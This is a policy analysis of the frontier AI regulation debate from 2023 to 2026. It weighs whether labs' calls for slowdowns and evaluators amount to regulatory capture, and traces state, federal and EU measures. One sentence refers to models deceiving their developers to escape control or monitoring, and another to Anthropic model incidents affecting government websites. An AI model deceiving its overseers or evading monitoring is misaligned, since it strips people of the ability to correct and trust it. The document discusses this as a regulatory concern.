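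But the delay probably set progress back by far less than six weeks, given Lifland's estimate of two or three days. A self-interested company would also want to protect a valuable model from thieves, and outsiders can't easily check when training would otherwise have begun. So the delay seems closer to the example in which 40 percent of self-interested companies would do the same than to the one in which 10 percent would. Moving researchers is probably stronger evidence, since it takes them away from work on the product.

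Anthropic had delayed a model before. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back the first version of Claude for about six months because it wasn't sure how safe the new technology was. OpenAI released ChatGPT first and became far better known. That delay probably set Anthropic back more than the recent one, although nobody could have known how popular chatbots would become.

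Karpf, however, concludes from Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public that Amodei's concern about safety comes second to commercial ambition. In September, as the company prepared for the sale, it had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion.

The sale is weaker evidence than Karpf suggests. A company that sincerely believed it should stay at the frontier to make AI safer would need a lot of money, and selling shares is an obvious way to raise it. If sincere and self-interested companies are about equally likely to sell shares, the sale does little to show which kind a company is. The sale matters more for how the company behaves afterward, because public shareholders can put pressure on a company that repeatedly delays its products, and even a sincere one may then find it harder to be cautious.

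The timing of Amodei's change of mind is just as hard to interpret. In September he wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. By the time he called for a slowdown, the risks had become clearer and Anthropic had taken the lead, so his change of position could reflect sincere concern or self-interest. It would be more revealing if Anthropic fell behind and still supported a rule that made catching up harder.

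Amodei has also promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic gives up nothing today by making this promise, and it would itself decide whether the condition had been met.

### Who pays the embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators could help outsiders find out whether Anthropic's precautions are as costly as it says, but a company that invites evaluators can also ask them to leave. Karpf doubts they would remain independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors have power only because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines.

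Karpf's other objection is that pay could bias evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who does similar work at the next desk for $80,000 will probably apply for a job at Anthropic before long, and may hesitate to write a harsh report about a future employer. If the evaluator earns $400,000, the money may come from people who have invested heavily in the company. Karpf compares this with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

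METR, which Amodei named as a possible evaluator, has attracted similar criticism. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff, isn't meaningfully independent, and could lose whatever authority it has if Anthropic chose to take it away. Anthropic's redactions to METR's November report partly support this, because METR could not overrule them. But METR publicly disclosed the redactions, which an evaluator that the company fully controlled probably wouldn't have done.

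Amodei's November plan would make evaluators compulsory, which addresses Karpf's objection about government power but not the one about pay. Lawmakers could make evaluators' income independent of the company's wishes by charging every frontier developer a fee and having a public body choose and pay the evaluators. They could also make evaluators wait a year or two before taking a job at a company they had inspected. Both changes would be useful even if everyone at Anthropic were sincere, because friendly colleagues and well-paid job offers can influence honest people too.

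### Why a good motive does not make a good rule

A Sunday closing law has the same effect on drinking whether Baptists or bootleggers persuaded the legislature to pass it. Likewise, a fixed 60-day wait for every frontier developer would delay research by the same amount whether Amodei proposed it out of fear or ambition. A sincere supporter can design a rule that accidentally crushes small competitors, and a rule can prevent a disaster even if its supporters are selfish.

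Under Wei and colleagues' definition, a selfish motive is not enough to make a policy regulatory capture. A company must have influenced the policy, and the policy must be against the public interest. Sacks's charge against the November plan therefore depends on what its costs would do to start-ups, not on Anthropic's reasons for proposing it. Karpf's objections to embedded evaluators are useful because they don't depend on motive either, and would apply just as well if a university had proposed the idea.

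Motives matter more when the public has to rely on a company's judgement. Officials who can't test a model themselves may have to trust its developer's description of the risks. They may also let the developer write a technical standard, or accept a voluntary promise instead of a law. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a voluntary promise, and the company can shorten it whenever a rival gets too close. A legal waiting period would depend much less on Anthropic's sincerity, if someone else decided which models it covered and when it ended.

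## How lawmakers have weighed the two arguments, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, almost every American proposal to regulate frontier AI has met the objection that it would protect the largest companies. Legislators have usually responded by exempting smaller companies. By December 2026 three states had laws on frontier AI, but Congress had passed none, and the strongest delays to new models had come from the executive branch.

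### The first proposals, 2023 and 2024

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked governments to impose a six-month pause if the labs refused one, but no government did. Musk signed the letter while setting up his own AI company, which gave critics an early reason to suspect the motives of people who wanted a slowdown.

When Altman asked senators in May 2023 to license powerful models, he said the rules shouldn't burden start-ups or open-source developers. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside him and also wanted a new agency, warned that badly designed rules might do little except keep small companies out. Congress created no agency. In 2024, a bipartisan group led by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, recommended that the government spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards. ABC News' *Tech CEOs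 call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that little followed.

California came much closer to acting. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe, undergo outside audits and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supported it on safety grounds. The start-up investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator opposed it, arguing that it would discourage new companies and open-weight models.

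OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, though the largest companies should have welcomed it if it mainly protected incumbents. Anthropic asked for changes. After legislators made several of them, it wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Musk supported the bill.

Both houses of California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Newsom wrote that the bill could give the public a false sense of security, because it covered only the largest and most expensive models and smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That limit was also the bill's main protection for small companies, so the provision that answered the competition argument became a reason for the veto. Newsom also worried about holding back innovation, and the industry had lobbied hard, so the bill's narrow coverage may not have been his only reason.

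### Disclosure without delay, 2025

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, dropped the audits and the duty to withhold dangerous models. It kept the disclosure rules, which a group of experts appointed by Newsom had recommended. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European commitments. The law also set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that could help researchers and start-ups who can't afford their own. While an exemption only avoids reducing competition, the cluster could increase it.

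New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way after the legislature passed it in June 2025. The original version forbade developers to release a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the bill's fines could hurt smaller companies, and its sponsors replied that it didn't apply to those companies. Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz complained that the bill would hurt the United States while its adversaries raced ahead. Governor Hochul signed the bill in December, after negotiating changes that removed the ban on risky releases. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the final version.

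Illinois has since passed its own law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The California and New York laws require developers to disclose more than before, but neither requires them to wait before releasing a model or using it in research.

### The fight over state laws

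Companies that disliked the state laws could also ask Congress to override them. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that start-ups couldn't follow 50 sets of rules and that the United States had to stay ahead of China. Amodei and state officials from both parties publicly opposed the ban. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, worried that it would weaken protections for children and musicians.

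The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That count exaggerates the opposition, because Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to keep the ban, voted to remove it once he had lost. Still, the needs of start-ups weren't enough to keep a majority behind the ban, given worries about children and the powers of the states.

In October 2025, Clark published an essay about his fear of what AI was becoming. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, responded by accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

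Amodei answered a week later that SB 53's revenue threshold exempted start-ups, and that Anthropic had no reason to harm them because many were its customers. The exemption answers the charge about costs well, at least for SB 53. The charge that Anthropic was mainly responsible for the wave of state laws was also weak. State legislators had introduced hundreds of AI bills, most on subjects such as deepfakes and hiring, and Anthropic had criticised New York's AI legislation.

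Republican leaders then tried to add an override to the annual defence bill, and failed again. In December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He cited both earlier reasons, the burden on start-ups and the race with foreign adversaries. The order couldn't cancel a state's law by itself, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

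### A federal bill that promised not to slow anything

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a federal AI law that overrode state laws. Complaints about compliance costs had not made a compromise possible. The Institute for Law & AI reports that he finally persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that she was motivated by Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities.

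Their draft of June 2026 would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. It also set out federal duties, which went further than the states' in one respect. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that an event could count as a critical safety incident even if nobody had yet been hurt. But unlike the state laws, the draft did not include cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), the White House had been sceptical of any plan to place strict requirements on companies.

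When Amodei proposed stricter federal rules the same month, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of using the rules to lock in its dominance.

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the override during seven weeks of consultation and introduced the result, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Capitol Releases reports that Public Knowledge supported it. Public Knowledge is a consumer group that has long campaigned against the power of large technology companies, so it had reason to object to a rule that entrenched them. The bill's tiers, which place the heaviest duties on the biggest developers, probably helped win the group's support.

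The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act presented it as a way to strengthen oversight of advanced AI, not to slow its development. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes Trahan promising to protect the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive". The House referred the bill to two committees on the day the sponsors introduced it (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

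Also on 23 July, two senators and two representatives, split evenly between the parties, introduced a bill to let AI labs share information about security threats. According to the summary from the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026), the bill includes protections against anti-competitive behaviour, such as allowing the attorney general to ask a court for an injunction. Concerns about competition shaped this safety bill without weakening it much.

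### "Pacing the Frontier" and the delays of the summer

The employees' statement, published five days later on 28 July, was more cautious than its title. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network says in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) that many signatories wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. The statement called for an international effort, and its signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

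One group of lawmakers proposed a modest bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. It would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests AI models, to track how far AI systems can do AI research themselves. The office of Rep. George Whitesides presents the bill as a direct response to the statement, which by then had more than 1,300 signatures. Monitoring would cost start-ups almost nothing, and officials would need the information before they could sensibly impose a waiting period.

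Meanwhile, the Trump administration was delaying models without any new law. Nolan reports that Anthropic fully suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to parts of it. These were slowdowns in the sense used in this debate, and they affected the leading companies. The government imposed them for national security, with few published rules, and the cost to start-ups played no visible part in its decisions.

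Although the administration opposed slowing AI, its officials were willing to hold back a particular model that alarmed them. They objected to giving Congress, the states or the companies a general power to set the pace of AI development.

### Rival executives agree, and Washington does not

By early September, the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had drawn new attention to the risks, and legislators were begging House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session to deal with AI. Amodei's essay of 12 September and the endorsements from Musk, Altman and Hassabis followed. Altman also said OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

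Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further than moderate rules, by forcing a pause and making the most advanced AI illegal. The threat of such measures gives executives a selfish reason to support moderate rules, but a different one from wanting to burden start-ups.

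Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, writing that if they refused, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Anthropic partly met the challenge with a 14-day wait, announced in November. The challenge was harder to meet than it sounded, because Sacks also argued that slowing down would let foreign adversaries catch up.

Schiff drew the opposite conclusion from the companies' statements. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), the California Democrat welcomed the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted a law requiring every company to admit them. The law would hold executives to their word whether or not they were sincere.

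On 14 September, Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy". ABC News reports that Vice President JD Vance was cautious and that Johnson largely deferred to the White House. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested Coxon's resignation had been "orchestrated".

Opinion didn't divide neatly by party, though. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) found that Democrats generally wanted heavier rules but that both parties were internally divided. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed for a Senate vote on their AI bill. Sanders and the Trump ally Steve Bannon were due to speak at the same AI conference.

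Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, counted 11 AI bills that had passed committee, none of which had reached the House floor by 17 September. Suspicion of the companies made this delay easier to defend, but it can't explain all of it. Congress had also failed for years to pass a bipartisan bill on children's safety online, which the technology companies could hardly have used as a barrier against start-ups. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, offered a simpler explanation: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

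### The accord of 29 September and the loss of trust

The administration chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September the leading labs signed an accord at the White House in which they agreed to police themselves. OpenAI was preparing to release new products at the same time. Curi and Fried (2026) present this contrast as one of the industry's contradictions in *The AI industry's contradictions take center stage in Washington, Silicon Valley*.

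A voluntary accord avoids the usual competition objection because it places no burden on companies that don't sign, but it gives the public little protection if a signatory backs out. The companies seem to have expected tougher treatment later. Gold (2026), in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*, reports that they were bracing for a Democratic Congress despite their warm welcome at the White House.

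Relations soon deteriorated. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that Amodei attended the White House gathering without disclosing safety incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. Anthropic told officials on 8 October and published an account the next evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic says it briefed the White House and the affected agencies once it completed its reviews. Whichever account is fairer, the episode is a good argument for compulsory reporting deadlines because it shows how much discretion a company has under a voluntary system.

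Anthropic then published a draft bill that would have overridden state AI laws, a step the company had generally opposed. The draft defined a catastrophic incident as one that caused at least 50 deaths. This threshold was similar to the one in California's law, but it drew a backlash, and Anthropic's head of public affairs withdrew parts of the bill.

OpenAI had published its own blueprint in June for a federal law that would adopt requirements from the state laws and then override those laws. Reviewers in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) object that the blueprint's most important requirements, including risk evaluations and outside audits, depend on methods that nobody has yet developed. If Congress overrode state laws before those methods existed, companies could spend years under weaker rules than they face now. Alex Bores, a New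 York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, accused OpenAI of offering vague proposals when its real aim was to stop states from regulating.

The two companies' positions have differed since 2024, but in 2026 both drafted federal rules that would override the states:

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Found that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, after amendments | Opposed it |
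| SB 53 (2025) | Endorsed it | Asked California to accept federal or European commitments instead |
| Ten-year ban on enforcing state laws (2025) | Opposed it | Had asked the White House for relief from state laws |
| Federal law (2026) | Drafted a bill that overrode state laws, then withdrew parts of it | Published a blueprint that would override state laws |

An override could help small firms, since one set of rules is cheaper to follow than 50. But start-ups below the thresholds in state frontier AI laws would gain little from overriding those laws, which don't apply to them. The main savings would go to large developers.

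By late October, lawmakers in both parties were tired of executives who alternated between promising prosperity and predicting doom. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, complained to Amodei about "panic-inducing commentary". Anthropic and OpenAI also faced a developing FTC investigation.

### Strong rules without the companies' help

Some of the companies' harshest critics want more regulation. Timothy Noah supports regulation in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026) and calls Trump a fool for saying that none is needed, but he doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, told Curi that the public can't trust billionaires with decisions about its safety.

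Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025, warned in a 2023 essay for *The New York Times* that AI could strengthen the dominance of large technology companies, because a few of them control the computing power and data that start-ups need. She argued that the government should regulate AI and enforce existing law against fraud, collusion and unfair competition, with no exception for a new technology. Her argument implies that this dominance predates any safety rules, and that start-ups would still depend on their largest rivals for computing power if a legislature rejected every slowdown.

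Hawley's position is close to this, since he wants government testing of frontier models but rejects an antitrust exemption for their developers. Sacks and Cruz also reject the exemption, but they oppose most of the rules too. They think the best protection against entrenchment is to let companies compete with neither an exemption nor special rules. Their position is consistent and would keep the market open to newcomers, but it leaves nobody to stop a race in which each company spends too little on safety.

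After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, several senators combined the safety and competition arguments in one programme. In a letter to the candidates for majority leader, John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked them to support outside evaluation of AI models, examine how to promote competition and open-source development, and consider banning recursive self-improvement (Office of Sen. Hickenlooper, 2026). He also suggested a select committee on AI.

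Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who was challenging Schumer for the leadership, replied with a plan for mandatory independent evaluation and liability for developers. Giella (2026) reports in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* that Van Hollen also called for the full Senate to consider the American Innovation and Choice Online Act. Earlier versions of that bill would have stopped the largest online platforms from favouring their own products over those of rivals that depend on the platforms.

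Using separate laws for the two aims makes sense for the reason Tinbergen gave. Lawmakers can then use an evaluation rule to find dangerous models and a competition law to deal with the power of large platforms. Hickenlooper's aims could still conflict, because a developer can't easily promote open-weight models and also guarantee that nobody will use them for automated AI research. The developer loses control of each model once people download it.

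### The appeals of 30 November and three bills

On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, the leading labs appealed for limits within hours of one another. Amodei published the plan that includes the waiting period. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with labs proving that their safeguards work before each new level. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. VandeHei and Allen quote Mustafa Suleyman, head of AI at Microsoft, as saying "there is no path forward without regulation".

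OpenAI's idea resembles a capability cap more than a waiting period, so followers might catch up while the leaders try to prove that their safeguards work. Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture against Amodei's plan, this time because of its fixed costs.

By then, members of Congress had begun writing stronger bills. On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs argues that no industry should police itself. Maloy, the only Republican of the three, stresses that the bill would leave Utah and other states free to set their own safeguards. Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act the same day, and Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to news releases carried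 by Targeted News Service.

None of the three would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Only months earlier, Obernolte's cooperation had depended on a three-year override. Dropping it may have put his support at risk. He hadn't formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act by early December, although Trahan was still talking to him.

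Of the three, only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with the pace of development. Under it, CAISI could make companies set and obey limits on how quickly their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to develop them. It could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. These powers look broad enough for CAISI to impose Amodei's waiting period. Government evaluators would test models both before companies used them internally and before release, and developers would be liable for unintended harm their models caused to others.

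Most of these provisions would take effect 18 months after the bill became law, although the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, CAISI couldn't impose a waiting period until September 2028. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that AI can complete would grow 32-fold in those 18 months. The delay would give officials time to hire staff and write standards, but it is far longer than any wait the rule would impose on a developer.

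As of 4 December, the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft and no chamber had passed any of the three bills. The executive branch was again moving faster, and its task force on superintelligence, the SI Force, had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. The order adds a deadline to September's voluntary approach, but a later administration could drop the order more easily than it could repeal a law.

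### How Europe treated small developers

European governments faced the same dispute in 2023 while negotiating the EU's AI Act. France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct instead of binding rules for the models behind systems like ChatGPT. They feared that binding rules would hold back young European developers, including Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. The final law placed light duties on most general-purpose models and the strictest duties on models that posed systemic risk.

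Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft in February 2024, soon after the negotiations ended. Some members of the European Parliament complained that arguments for protecting a European challenger had also helped a large American company. Their complaint reversed the usual charge of regulatory capture, because a large company might have gained from a weaker rule that a small one had requested.

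The EU's AI Act helps small firms in ways other than exempting them. They get free priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under official supervision, and they can submit simpler paperwork. Their maximum fines are also lower. The limit for breaking the rules on high-risk products is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small one. A firm with €20 million in revenue therefore risks at most €600,000, while one with €50 billion risks up to €1.5 billion.

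This approach lowers small firms' compliance costs but keeps them subject to the law, so it leaves fewer gaps than an exemption would. Pressure for further relief continued, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules and extending some of these benefits to medium-sized companies.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, launched on 9 November 2026, required much less of its signatories. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. Like the White House accord, it can do little harm to start-ups, and it can't stop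 a race between signatories and other companies.

### When the competition argument decided the outcome

The competition argument has been most effective against the companies' request for an antitrust exemption. Officials and senators rejected that request largely because it might help the leading companies. The argument has been less decisive against safety laws. It came closest to blocking one with SB 1047, but Newsom's stated objection was that the bill covered too few models.

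Far more often, the argument led lawmakers to narrow a measure. It helped to produce the revenue and spending thresholds in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act. These thresholds exempted smaller developers but left the duties of the largest intact, so they do little harm to safety as long as the largest developers remain the main source of danger.

Hochul's removal of New York's ban on risky releases is harder to justify on the same grounds. The legislature's version already exempted a typical start-up, so the change did nothing for start-ups like that. It helped the companies that supporters of the competition argument want to restrain. Legislators who want to protect small firms should ask whether a proposed change exempts those firms or weakens the rule for everybody.

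Rivalry with China and fears about national security mattered more in Washington than the cost to start-ups, but they both helped and hurt the case for a slowdown. Sacks used the rivalry to argue against one. Yet export controls kept Anthropic's models off the market for weeks, and fear of Mythos's hacking abilities brought Trahan into negotiations. So far, a slowdown has had a better chance when officials describe it as protecting the country from attack than when they describe it as pacing an industry.

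Party control has mattered at least as much, because congressional leaders who deferred to a hostile president brought no frontier bill to a vote. The new Congress will change only part of that. Hickenlooper expects Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats, 4 short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster and 11 short of the 67 needed to override a veto. Republicans like Maloy, who wants outside checks on AI companies but also to leave room for the states, will therefore decide whether any of the three bills becomes law while Trump is president.
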